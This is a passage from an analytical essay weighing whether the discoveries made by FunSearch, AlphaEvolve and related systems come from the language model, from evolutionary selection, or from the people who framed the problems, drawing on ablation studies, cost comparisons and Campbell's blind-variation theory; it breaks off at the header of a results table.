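In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives a more ambitious reply to the objection. He argues that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who writes "8633, 89, 97" only has to multiply two primes they chose. A model that reads the page from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is far harder than multiplying when the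 numbers are large. The people who wrote the results section of a scientific paper had also already done the experiment, whereas the model has to work out what they found. A model can therefore keep lowering its prediction error long after it has matched the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky also claims that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and this drew more criticism. One commenter called the comparison a type error, pointing out that human brains also try to predict what their senses will report, and that this task has no upper limit either. Another objected that even if perfect prediction is extremely hard, that is no reason to think a model of realistic size will come close to it. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rejecting the argument that training on human text cannot make a model smarter than the text. That narrower claim seems right. The training objective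 doesn't limit models to human level, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will reach that level.

A predictor can also be more skilled than its writing shows. Yudkowsky himself compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes. A model that could write a better priority function than any human might still write an ordinary one, because ordinary functions are what usually come next in human code. FunSearch's prompt works against this tendency by asking for an improvement on earlier functions, and the evaluator then selects the programs that score well. The biologist's rule of thumb concerns a typical output and may well be correct, but FunSearch can succeed even if very few of its programs work. If only one sample in 100,000 is an unusual program that works, a run of a million samples still contains about ten.

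Another commenter on the essay sets out the computer scientist Yann LeCun's argument that errors build up as a model generates text, which makes longer outputs less reliable. In LeCun's account, each word takes the model slightly further from the human text it was trained on, and the model builds on its own mistakes as if they were true. In a chess commentary, for example, it may write that a queen has been captured when it has not, and then analyse a position that does not exist. The argument dates from 2023 and has less force against newer models, which are better at detecting their errors. It has little force against FunSearch, even with a model from that time, because the functions were short and each new prompt started from code that had already run successfully, so errors had few chances to accumulate.

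### Replacing the model in FunSearch

FunSearch is a good test of these arguments because its developers tried it with two models that, as far as is known, were trained only to predict existing text and code. Many newer models are also trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, so their abilities may have a different origin.

Codey is based on PaLM 2, which Google trained on a large amount of publicly available source code, among other text, according to the company's *Introducing PaLM 2*. Google's *Foundation Models* adds that Codey was trained further on a large set of high-quality, permissively licensed code. Neither description mentions training on rewards or human ratings, but neither is detailed enough to rule it out.

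StarCoder, the alternative, is much better documented. *StarCoder* (2023), from the open research collaboration BigCode, describes a model with 15.5 billion parameters. Its developers trained a base version on one trillion tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes, and then trained it further on 35 billion tokens of Python. The data came from The Stack, a public collection. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of overlap between training data and programming tests, reports that The Stack draws on GitHub repositories from 2015 to 2022 and that the part used for StarCoder included about 12 million Python files. The training data therefore predates FunSearch's results.

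Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared Codey and StarCoder by running FunSearch five times with each on the symmetric admissible set I(15,10), which had raised the bound on the cap set capacity to 2.2194. A complete set contains 3,003 vectors, each of length 15 with ten non-zero entries. Codey found the complete set in two runs and StarCoder in none, but StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the earlier bound of 2.2180.

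StarCoder's result matters more to the dispute about imitation. The model was trained to predict code that people had written by 2022, and its parameters never changed during the search, yet it helped to produce something better than the best published result. Imitation training evidently does not prevent a model from contributing to a discovery. The gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. If they were equally good and two of the ten runs succeeded, both successes would be Codey's in 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, or about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that FunSearch is not very sensitive to the choice of model, as long as the model has had enough training on code.

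They also tried replacing the language model with a hand-designed procedure that changed programs at random. It inserted a new variable at a random place and set it to the result of a random operation, such as a product, remainder or square root, on existing variables or constants. It deleted each existing operation with a probability of 10 per cent, and it sometimes replaced one operation or input with another. The skeleton and evaluator stayed the same.

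Random changes did far worse. FunSearch with Codey needed about two million programs to find the complete set. The random procedure produced more than 50 million, and none of its runs came within 240 vectors of completing the set. The runs had stopped improving by then, so more time would probably not have helped. This is the best evidence that the language model contributes something that selection cannot easily replace. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute the difference to the common patterns and routines that language models learn from human programs. Traditional genetic programming, which evolves programs without a language model, requires people to decide for each problem which changes to allow.

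An opponent can point out that random mutation still did better than the researchers had expected. They rightly took this as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure contribute. If random mutation can produce a large admissible set, the language model cannot deserve all the credit when a search that uses it produces one.

But the random procedure was built using the language model's earlier results. The researchers had adjusted it so that it could, in principle, reproduce some of the best programs FunSearch had already found. Even with those programs as a guide, they kept finding missing operations that they had to add by hand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also restricted the search to symmetric sets because they had noticed the symmetry in a program from an earlier run, which Codey wrote for vectors of length 12. Without the restriction, FunSearch could not complete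 I(15,10) even with a language model. A random procedure designed without any of these results would presumably have done worse.

The comparison may overstate how much the language model's knowledge of code contributed, because the two methods also differed in how they changed programs. The language model is given two programs and can rewrite a whole function at once, whereas the random procedure changed a single program a few operations at a time. A mechanical procedure that made larger changes and combined programs might close part of the gap.

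The symmetry may reflect the model's influence. Before imposing any restriction, the researchers ran FunSearch five times on the sets of length 12, and three runs found a complete set. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1 per cent of complete sets are. The chance of three randomly picked complete sets all being symmetric is less than one in a million, so something in the system strongly favours symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to FunSearch's bias towards objects with short descriptions and to the model's tendency to produce code that looks human-written.

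Only the second is clearly a reason to credit the model, since the database favors short programs regardless of their source. Running the random procedure on the unrestricted problem would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers compared the methods only after imposing the symmetry.

Even a perfect replacement test would show only that a part is needed, not that the new idea came from it, so the question of credit would remain partly open. When the researchers kept Codey but removed the evolutionary loop, so that the model saw only the starting program, it did not find the complete set either.

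### Cheap and expensive models in AlphaEvolve

If the novelty comes from the language model, a better model should produce better results. Georgiev and colleagues tested this by running AlphaEvolve with two models, one costing about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. In their main test problem, the goal is to find a non-negative function, with a fixed area under its curve, whose overlap with shifted mirror images of itself stays as low as possible. They chose this problem because candidate functions are quick to score.

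The expensive model made somewhat better suggestions. Over 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. But each call cost so much less that running the cheapest model many times was the most economical way to beat the published bound, for a few dollars in total. On this problem, the ability to write reasonable code seems to matter much more than deeper mathematical skill.

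The ratio of calls tended to grow with difficulty, however, and on Nikodym sets the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. If the generator only had to supply variety, enough cheap suggestions should eventually have made up for their lower quality. The failure is some evidence that these constructions depend on knowledge or skill that only the stronger model had, though a much longer run might still have succeeded.

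AlphaEvolve's results on two-dimensional Nikodym sets show more directly that what the language model has learned matters. With q points on a line, the number of points AlphaEvolve managed to leave out of the set at first grew only about as fast as q log q. After the researchers told it what size was possible, it immediately found sets where that number grew as fast as q^(3/2). The hint did not contain a construction, and the language model is the only part of the system that can use a sentence in English, so the model must already have been able to produce the method, either by reproducing it from published work or by deriving it.

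Runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker model sometimes did better than runs that used only expensive ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that different models propose different approaches, so a weaker model adds variety even if most of its ideas are worse. This fits the view that results depend on what each model has learned, but it also fits the view that the generator mainly supplies variation for selection.

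Results from an independent system are similarly mixed. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, built an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve and ran it with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a relatively small model that anyone can download, and with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On the problem of placing 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, the small model overtook AlphaEvolve's published result after about 900 calls, which cost around $6. The Gemini models needed only about 400 calls, but at a cost of around $35. Across nine problems, the small model found the better solution on four and the Gemini models on five. The models seem to have different strengths, with neither option consistently better, although these are best results from small numbers of runs and some of the differences may be luck.

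The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from comparing FunSearch with AlphaEvolve. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, yet it produced the cap set and the improved capacity bound, which are among the clearest discoveries in this field. If the model's knowledge were the source of the novelty, more knowledge should have helped FunSearch too.

A defender can answer that FunSearch's sparse prompts and short functions gave a better model little to work with. Once a model can write sensible variations on such a function, extra ability has no obvious use. AlphaEvolve's fuller prompts and longer programs give a stronger model more to work with. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper on Nikodym sets, and within a few hundred iterations it had turned the paper's complicated construction into working code and slightly improved on it. A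 system that relies on its model for this kind of work will benefit from a stronger one.

The answer is plausible, but accepting it means granting that the model in FunSearch contributed a general skill at writing code, which several models of the time could have supplied, and that the specific choices that led to 512 points must owe a good deal to the rest of the system. The case that the model supplied mathematical ideas is stronger for AlphaEvolve, particularly on problems like the Nikodym sets, where a cheaper model in the same loop fell short.

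## The case that repeated selection supplied the novelty

According to the selection account, most of what the generator proposes is useless, and the system built the function that produced the 512-point cap set by keeping many improvements.

People who hold this view can accept that the generator matters, since selection needs proposals to choose from, and that a language model does far better than random mutation. But they claim that even a good generator would have produced nothing remarkable if the system had not scored its proposals and built on the best ones.

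### Campbell's theory of blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a general theory of this kind in 1960, called *blind variation and selective retention*. In this theory, a thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. The theory resembles Darwin's, but Campbell did not cite Darwin. Simonton (2022) points out in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that the philosopher Alexander Bain had published similar ideas in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*.

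Blind does not mean random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is following a system, but is still blind as to which key will open the door. Campbell never defined the term precisely. Simonton, who has spent decades developing the theory, defines it using three quantities between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Blindness is then 1 − v, and the creativity of an idea is

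c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v).

A creative idea must therefore be unlikely, useful and surprising. When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, p = u = v = 1, so c = 0. Simonton measures the opposite quality, *sightedness*, as p · u · v. If p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5, both measures equal 0.25, so the same idea can be partly sighted and partly blind.

A language model's proposals seem to fall into this middle region. It is unclear what information a model has about a program's usefulness, but we can count how often its proposals are improvements. Assumpção and colleagues did this for CodeEvolve on three problems, using a relatively small model. When they asked the model to refine a program that already scored well, between 15.5 and 27.7 per cent of its proposals improved on that program. Most proposals therefore failed, but there were fewer than six failures for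 each improvement. The researchers conclude that brute-force filtering does not dominate the search.

These averages hide how steeply the success rate falls as programs get better. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, the model improved 74 per cent of the weakest quarter of working programs but only 13 per cent of the best quarter. On another problem the figures were 64 and 12 per cent. CodeEvolve's more exploratory procedure, which rewrites the instructions in the prompt, improved at most 3 per cent of the best programs. Almost any sensible code improves a poor program, but the model cannot reliably pick out in advance what will improve a good one. Its proposals therefore become more like blind guesses as a run goes on, and records come late in the run.

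Critics of Campbell's theory object that it is a tautology, and Simonton admits that his version can look like one, because his definition of creativity already includes not knowing in advance whether the idea will work. Nobody knew in advance that the 512-point function would succeed, so by this definition it was a blind variation, however much skill went into it. The theory therefore cannot settle where the credit belongs, which depends on how many trials the system needed and how much the later ones built on the earlier ones.

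*The Principle of Blind Variation*, an undated web essay, makes a bolder claim on Campbell's behalf. It argues that informed guesses do not count against his theory, because the knowledge behind them came from earlier trial and error and was retained in memory. By this reasoning, the generator's knowledge of code comes from the many trials of human programmers. The argument has some merit, since programmers ran and corrected much of the code that is public. But it broadens the theory so much that it includes the rival account. The dispute about FunSearch concerns selection inside the scoring loop, and whatever the generator learned before the run counts as the model's contribution.

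### How far selection can shift a model's output

The simplest form of selection is to draw n programs from the same prompt and keep the best. Its power has an exact limit. Suppose no two programs tie, and let x be the fraction of the model's output that scores lower than a given program. For a single draw, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·x^(n−1), because the other n − 1 programs must all rank lower. The usual measure of how far this moves the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. It comes to

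∫₀¹ n·x^(n−1) · ln(n·x^(n−1)) dx = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the shift smaller, so this is an upper bound. For the two million programs that FunSearch needed to complete the admissible set I(15,10), the bound is about 13.5 nats (a *nat* is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). A thousand times as many samples would raise the bound by only about 6.9 nats.

A hypothetical example shows how small a shift of 13.5 nats can be. Suppose a record-setting program differs from the starting program by four changes, and the model makes each one independently in 1 of 1,000 attempts. A single draw then has a 1 in 10^12 chance of containing all four, and two million draws from the starting prompt have only about a two in a million chance of finding the program. Making the program nearly certain to appear would take a shift of about 27.6 nats.

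Now suppose that the changes come in a fixed order, that each one raises the score, and that the system keeps each improved program and puts it in the next prompt. The model needs about 1,000 attempts on average to make the first change and about 1,000 more to make the second, because it starts from a program that already includes the first. All four changes take about 4,000 attempts instead of 10^12.

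The bound helps explain the difference. A single choice among 4,000 programs shifts the output by at most 7.3 nats. Four successive choices, each among 1,000 programs, can shift it by up to 5.9 nats each, or 23.6 in total, compared with four successive proposals without selection. Within a round, the shift grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, but the shifts from successive rounds add up. This is the main mathematical argument for *cumulative* selection, in which each round starts from the winners of the last.

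The example depends heavily on the assumption that every change raises the score. Suppose the first change has no effect until the second is also in place. A program with only the first change then scores no higher, so the system has no reason to prefer it. If the model has to make both changes in one attempt, the chance is one in a million, and the expected total rises from 4,000 draws to just over a million. If only all four together raise the score, there are no partial improvements for selection to keep, and the expected number of draws returns to 10^12. A useful first change may also lower the score, and a system that keeps only its best program will then discard it.

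Designers try to reduce this problem by keeping some programs that do not look promising. FunSearch does this with its islands and by relaxing its preference for high scores at times. It also groups programs with equal scores, so a change with no immediate effect can survive. Within a group, though, it favors shorter programs, which slightly disadvantages code that does nothing yet.

*From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) describes a system called CALM that adds a working program to its collection if its score differs from every score already there. A program that scores worse than its parent can therefore stay and become a parent itself, while one that improves on a weak parent is rejected if its score is already in the collection. In the invented example, this rule would keep a first change that lowered the score and discard one that left it the same. The paper also mentions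 a system that stores every program in a tree, so the search can return to candidates that did badly at first.

If two changes often occur together in human code, a language model may write both at once far more often than one time in a million. A scoring loop with a good generator can therefore cross gaps that would stop a loop that uses random mutation, so the contributions of the model and of selection are not simply additive.

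### FunSearch without its evolutionary parts

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested how much selection contributed by removing parts of FunSearch and running each version five times to try to find I(15,10) again. The complete system found it in two of its five runs.

The version without evolution put only the starting program in every prompt, which amounts to best-of-n sampling, and it never found the full set. A version with one island instead of ten also failed in all five runs, although its sets were large. A version that showed the model one earlier program at a time, so the model could not combine ideas from two, succeeded once and also did worse than the complete system on cap sets in eight dimensions.

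A difference of two successes to none could easily be luck. The average size of the sets is more informative, and by that measure the two most damaging changes the researchers tried were removing evolution and removing the skeleton. This fits the mathematics above, since making more independent draws is a poor substitute for building on earlier ones.

However, the test removes both selection and the information in good examples, because without evolution the model never sees a good priority function. A model given a few good functions by a person might have needed much less selection. In FunSearch, nobody had such functions to give, and selection was the only source of them.

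The number of failed runs also supports the selection account. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch 140 times on cap sets in eight dimensions, and only 4 runs reached 512 points. The researchers were therefore selecting too, by keeping the best result from many runs. At that success rate, a single run would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding the record, and just over 100 runs would be needed for a 95 per cent chance.

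Other problems were much easier. All 15 runs on various admissible sets improved on the earlier lower bound for the cap set capacity. In online bin packing, all ten runs produced a better rule than the two standard ones. On one set of test data, excess bins averaged 0.44 per cent, compared with 3.90 per cent for the better standard rule. The difference may arise because, as the worked example suggests, some problems offer a fairly continuous path of small gains, while the route to 512 points includes a step that brings no reward until something else is in place. The run statistics are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

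A large amount of search is not enough on its own. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also gave the admissible set problem to a leading conventional solver, which looks for the vectors directly. They split each problem into 1,024 parts and ran the solver on every part for at least 50 hours. Without hand-made restrictions, it completed the set with n = 9 and w = 5 but failed at n = 10 and w = 6. FunSearch, also without restrictions, completed every set they tried up to n = 12 and w = 7. They estimate that generating and testing the two million programs for I(15,10) with StarCoder on rented hardware would take about two days and cost $800 to $1,400. If selection supplied the novelty, it must have done so by selecting among programs, with the results of earlier rounds in the prompt, rather than through the amount of computation.

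### The same test on other systems

Early research in this field rarely compared evolution with plain sampling under equal conditions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, set out to do so with nine language models and four problems, including an admissible set with n = 15 and w = 10. They tested FunSearch, two other published methods and a very simple one of their own, which shows the model the best program so far, asks for another, and switches to the new program if it scores higher.

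They also ran the language models without search, repeatedly giving them the problem and the starting program. After 100,000 queries, GPT-3.5's results were still well short of the best known solutions. The top programs improved steadily on average as the number of queries grew, but the best program hardly improved. With 500 queries, the simple evolutionary method got better average results than GPT-3.5 alone did with 5,000.

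This is now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest models in the study were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a better model may need less help. The ranking of the evolutionary methods also varied a good deal between problems and models, which is a reason to be careful with general claims about evolutionary search.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *SHINKAEVOLVE*, repeated the test with newer models in a system of the same type as AlphaEvolve. They compared three ways of choosing the program that the model should improve, using the problem of packing 26 circles into a square:

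- always start from the initial program, without feedback;
- always start from the best program so far;
- choose at random, with a preference for programs that score well and that the system has seldom used.

Starting from the initial program was the least effective. Starting from the best program gave rapid early gains and then stalled, as one would expect of a search that reaches a local optimum. With the random choice, results kept improving throughout the run. Each program's weight in that choice is a term that rises with its score, multiplied by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of programs the system has already derived from it. A program with nine descendants therefore has a tenth of the weight of an equally good program with none.

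Lange and colleagues got another large improvement by rejecting proposals that closely resembled programs already in the collection. This suggests that the number of proposals matters less than how much they differ.

Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve's complete method with a basic form of evolution and with no evolution at all. In packing 32 circles, only the complete method beat AlphaEvolve's published result. With 26 circles, basic evolution could match it but needed more than twice as many evaluations. The complete method found the best single solution on all nine problems, but a simpler version had a better average on two of them. With three runs per version, neither result is strong evidence.

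Another experiment varied how CodeEvolve's islands exchange programs. On the 32-circle problem, the best arrangement was a ring, in which each island exchanges programs only with its two neighbours. Letting every island exchange programs with every other did only slightly better on average than keeping them completely separate. Sharing successful programs is useful, but sharing them too freely soon fills all the islands with the same ones. FunSearch's poor results with a single island also suggest that some separation helps.

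Together these experiments show that building on earlier winners usually beats sampling from a fixed prompt, although plain sampling has rivaled evolution on some problems. They give much less support to the idea that winners emerge from millions of failures. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 26 circles with about 150 programs. With a generator that good, selection still determines which programs to build on, but from a much smaller pool.

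The changes also don't look much like small mutations. On the three problems that Assumpção and colleagues examined closely, between 86 and 94 per cent of the model's edits covered more than 80 per cent of the program's changeable code. The analogy with biological evolution is therefore loose, because a biological mutation typically affects a tiny part of the genome. Even a rewrite of most of the code may still use the same method as before, so the amount of new text is a poor measure of the amount of new thinking.

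### AlphaTensor, a search without a language model

If selection can produce new mathematics, it should be able to do so without a language model. The best example is AlphaTensor, the DeepMind system that found the scheme with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for multiplication schemes into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that records how far the current scheme is from being correct. Each move adds one multiplication to the scheme, and the player tries to turn every number into zero in as few moves as possible.

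For 2×2 matrices the board has 64 entries, of which eight are 1 and the rest are 0. The schoolbook method removes a single 1 with each move, so it takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, but each of its moves changes four or eight entries at once. Whichever of the seven comes first, it raises the number of non-zero entries from 8 to 10 or 12. A search that scored positions by counting non-zero entries, and kept only moves that lowered the count, would reject every one of Strassen's moves as a first move. This is a real case of the difficulty in the invented example, where the first step towards a better answer makes the score worse.

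AlphaTensor avoids the difficulty through reinforcement learning. It plays the game many times, and training adjusts its neural network based on the results. Since the reward depends on the length of the whole solution, the network can learn to make a move that looks bad at first. The system started with no knowledge of existing schemes, rediscovered Strassen's, and then found better ones than people had. Multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix takes 100 multiplications by the schoolbook method, 80 by the best method people had found, and 76 by AlphaTensor's. For some sizes, it found thousands of different schemes that match the best known count.

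A system can therefore discover mathematics without imitation training on human text or code, which significantly supports the selection account. But AlphaTensor does not search blindly, because its network learns from the outcomes of earlier games and makes better-informed moves in later ones. In one setting there are more than 10^33 possible moves at each step, too many for random play to succeed. FunSearch's model does not learn in this way, because its parameters stay fixed during a run.

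AlphaTensor also needed much specialised work. Fawzi and colleagues designed a neural network for this problem, generated artificial training data, and built in the symmetries of matrix multiplication. A language model that can already write code saves much of this effort, which is why FunSearch could move from cap sets to bin packing with a new evaluator and skeleton. The language model in such a system may mainly supply a way to search for novelty on many different problems, rather than the novelty itself.

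### When the generated program does the searching

In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model writes routines that do much of the searching, which makes it harder to measure selection by counting the model's proposals. To use invented numbers again, if the model writes 1,000 routines and each tests a million objects, the run examines a billion objects, none of which the model proposed directly.

ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 programs, but that figure counts the programs that the language models wrote and leaves out the arrangements those programs tried while they were running. The winning program first arranges the circles in a spiral and places some of them in the corners and along the edges. It then improves the arrangement with a standard numerical optimiser and simulated annealing.

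CodeEvolve's results suggest the same division of labour. On the three problems that Assumpção and colleagues studied in detail, higher-scoring programs tended to run for longer, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.56. The correlation between score and program length was weaker on all three, and close to zero on one. This pattern is consistent with the better programs doing more of the searching themselves, although a correlation cannot rule out other explanations.

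Search mode thus greatly increases the amount of selection behind a result, but it doesn't simply move credit from the model to selection. Simulated annealing is a textbook method, and the language model can write it because programmers have published it many times. The numerical optimiser in ShinkaEvolve's program uses the gradient, which indicates how the score will respond to small changes, to choose a promising direction before trying it. In Simonton's terms, its steps are largely sighted rather than blind.

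The gains from selection also accumulate in two places, the database of routines and the best object found so far. A mediocre routine can therefore score highly because it inherited a good object. Two experiments could separate these effects by removing one at a time. In the first, every routine would start from the same poor object, while the system kept evolving routines from the database. In the second, the system would pass on the best object but have the language model write each routine from scratch. If the second version did nearly as well as the full system, most of the progress would lie in the object, and evolving the routines would matter less than it appears.

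## The case that the people who framed the problems supplied the novelty

The language model and the selection procedure both work within limits that people set. Before a run starts, people choose the problem, decide how to represent a candidate, write the skeleton and the evaluator, and often put advice in the prompt. On the third account, most of what is new in a result comes from these decisions. The search space and the scoring objective together determine which candidate is best. A search still has to find that candidate, but many methods might succeed.

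The work on cap sets shows how much such decisions can matter. Improving the bound on the capacity would have taken a set of at least 586 points in eight dimensions. The 512-point set was too small, so the researchers had FunSearch look for admissible sets instead. FunSearch could not have made this switch itself because it could change only the priority function.

If this account is right, the results should depend heavily on the set-up and only slightly on the search method used within it. Researchers have tested both predictions.

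### Davis's criticism of the two systems

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has criticised both FunSearch and AlphaEvolve along these lines. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he notes that people have to provide the skeleton, the evaluator and a starting function for each new problem. He argues that if an AI of superhuman mathematical ability replaced the language model, it might be able to solve the cap set problem outright but would have no opportunity to do so, because nobody tells it what the functions in its prompt are for. He concludes that we can't infer anything about the model's knowledge of mathematics from FunSearch's success.

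This overstates the point a little, because FunSearch's prompt did contain a one-line description of the problem. Davis also doesn't claim that people supplied everything. He credits the evolutionary procedure with steering the functions towards large cap sets, and he admits that he cannot explain why the system worked so well on the problems its developers chose. His criticism supports the framing account mainly by elimination. If the model works without understanding the problem, and selection only compares numbers, then only the people involved understood the mathematics.

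Davis and FunSearch's developers disagree about which part of the program is harder to devise. In a passage that Davis quotes, the developers say that fixing the skeleton leaves FunSearch the part that is usually hardest to come up with. They say it also saves the model from rewriting familiar code, where one mistake would make the whole program useless. Davis thinks a good new skeleton is much harder to devise than a good priority function, and that this is why the model was not allowed to change the skeleton.

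Yet he was also surprised that the skeleton was so simple. It is about the simplest greedy algorithm possible, and he suggests several alternatives, such as a search that can swap points in and out of the set. This weakens the case that people supplied the novelty in the cap set result. If their main contribution to the program was an algorithm that any programmer could have written, the new idea probably didn't come from the skeleton.

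Davis (2025) points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that users can adjust the prompt, the evaluation and much else, and that finding the right settings for a problem may take a lot of experience and experiment. He asked the developers to publish the human time, computing resources and number of attempts behind each result, including failed attempts. Georgiev and colleagues later met part of this request by reporting all 67 problems they tried and a typical preparation time of a few hours. But a mathematician like Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's coauthors, can contribute a lot of mathematics in a few hours, so the preparation time is not enough to determine how much the people contributed.

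Davis is impressed by, among other things, the range of problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded. That range is hard to reconcile with the framing account, because if every success depended on an ingenious set-up, people would have needed to devise dozens of them in a short time.

### The skeleton and the symmetry

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the skeleton by removing part of it. The generator had to write code that produced a complete ordered list of the candidate vectors, rather than a priority function for single vectors, and the greedy procedure then went down the list as usual. All five runs of this version failed to complete the symmetric admissible set I(15,10).

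Every set could still be built after the change. Anyone with a good priority function can turn it into an ordered list by sorting the vectors. The skeleton seems to have helped by making good programs shorter and easier to write, so more of the model's proposals were worth scoring. A set-up can therefore matter even when it doesn't change which answers are possible.

The researchers made their most important contribution midway through the project. After FunSearch found a complete admissible set of length 12, they read the winning priority function, which sorts the 12 positions into four groups of three by their remainder when divided by four. They noticed that rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged.

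To see the pattern more clearly, they had FunSearch develop the function further with a new score,

s = |A| − 10⁻⁶ · r,

where |A| is the size of the admissible set and r is the number of vectors left out of the set despite having a higher priority than some vector in it. A low r means that the function itself describes the set well, without relying on the greedy procedure to filter out bad choices. There are only 531,441 vectors of length 12, so the penalty never reaches a full point and a larger set always wins. The resulting function was longer but made the grouping easier to see.

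A symmetric priority function does not guarantee a symmetric set, because the greedy procedure might accept a vector and reject its rotations. The researchers checked the set and found that it was symmetric. They then guessed that large symmetric sets existed for other lengths too, and rewrote the skeleton so that FunSearch could build only symmetric sets.

This made the search much smaller. Up to rotation, there are 11 ways to fill a group of three positions with the digits 0, 1 and 2. Four can be discarded because their rotations break the rules for admissible sets. For example, (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1) all have their non-zero entries in the same places. That leaves seven options for each group. A vector of length 15 has five groups, so FunSearch had to rank at most 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations instead of about 14.3 million (3¹⁵) vectors.

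About four-fifths of FunSearch's improvement to the capacity bound came after people imposed the symmetry. Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives "99.99% of the credit" for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team.

That figure seems too high. Recognising the symmetry, checking it and seeing how to use it took mathematical skill that FunSearch did not have. But the people found the symmetry in a program that the loop had produced without any instruction to look for symmetric sets, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that this program inspired their definition. The later gains needed both the program and the people who read it.

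### Scores and hints

AlphaEvolve's users have more ways to influence a run, and Georgiev and colleagues describe the choice of evaluator as critical. One of their problems asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. The obvious score counts the cylinders that touch and rules out illegal arrangements, but it gives two cylinders separated by a tiny gap no more credit than two that are far apart. The researchers instead used a continuous score based on distances, which made the search faster and more successful.

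A continuous score helps because it rewards the partial progress that selection builds on, so how much selection can achieve depends partly on how people wrote the score. But Georgiev and colleagues say that continuous scores worked better in some cases, not all, and they give no figures for the comparison.

They used the same approach for the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. People fixed the number of spheres in advance, and the evaluator scored how much the spheres overlapped by adding 2 − d for each pair of unit spheres whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

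Hints in the prompt can also have large effects. In the experiment on two-dimensional Nikodym sets, a hint that gave a possible size but no method eventually raised the number of points AlphaEvolve could leave out from the order of q log q to about q^(3/2). For q = 10,201, these expressions are about 94,000 and 1.03 million.

The people could give this hint only because mathematicians had already proved that such sets exist. The experiment therefore shows that hints help AlphaEvolve recover known results, which is weaker evidence about where new ones come from.

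A problem about *difference bases* is more relevant, because a hint led to a record. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6. Mathematicians measure a set's efficiency by k²/n, where k is its size and lower is better, so this example scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The best published set had 128 numbers and covered every difference up to 6,166, for a score of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this by itself. The researchers then gave it code for Singer difference sets, a known algebraic construction, and it brought the score down to 2.6390.

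In this case, people supplied the main mathematical ingredient, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to use it. But an automated literature search built on Gemini 2.5 suggested the problem, so even the choice of problem need not come from a person.

Advice can also limit what a run finds. One problem, about the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, has an exact answer of about 1.5675, and higher scores are better. Without help, AlphaEvolve's general constructions reached 1.5. With hints based on a published construction, it reached about 1.533, but the new constructions were essentially variations on the hints. Georgiev and colleagues observe more generally that AlphaEvolve gets as much as it can out of advice while keeping the basic idea of the advice.

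They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem. This is the most direct evidence that the people's knowledge matters, but it is an impression from many projects, not a controlled comparison. A poor set-up also hurt their own first attempt. Before they had thought of search mode, they asked AlphaEvolve to propose a function directly and made the evaluator try thousands of simple changes to it. This forced their own search method onto the system, and the results were poor, which they blame on their inexperience.

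### Simple sampling against elaborate search

The framing account also predicts that the search method should matter little within a given set-up. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. They compared ShinkaEvolve, the open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods.

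The first, *independent sampling*, gives the language model the same prompt 2,000 times and keeps the best program. The second, *sequential sampling*, starts with 20 independent programs. It then picks three at random from those that ran successfully, adds them and their scores to the prompt, and generates another 20. Six runs of ten rounds, each starting from nothing, produce a total of 1,200 programs. Neither method selects programs by score until the end, when it returns the best one.

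Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, which paid for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little advice about the mathematics. The table gives their results, along with AlphaEvolve's published ones for reference.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
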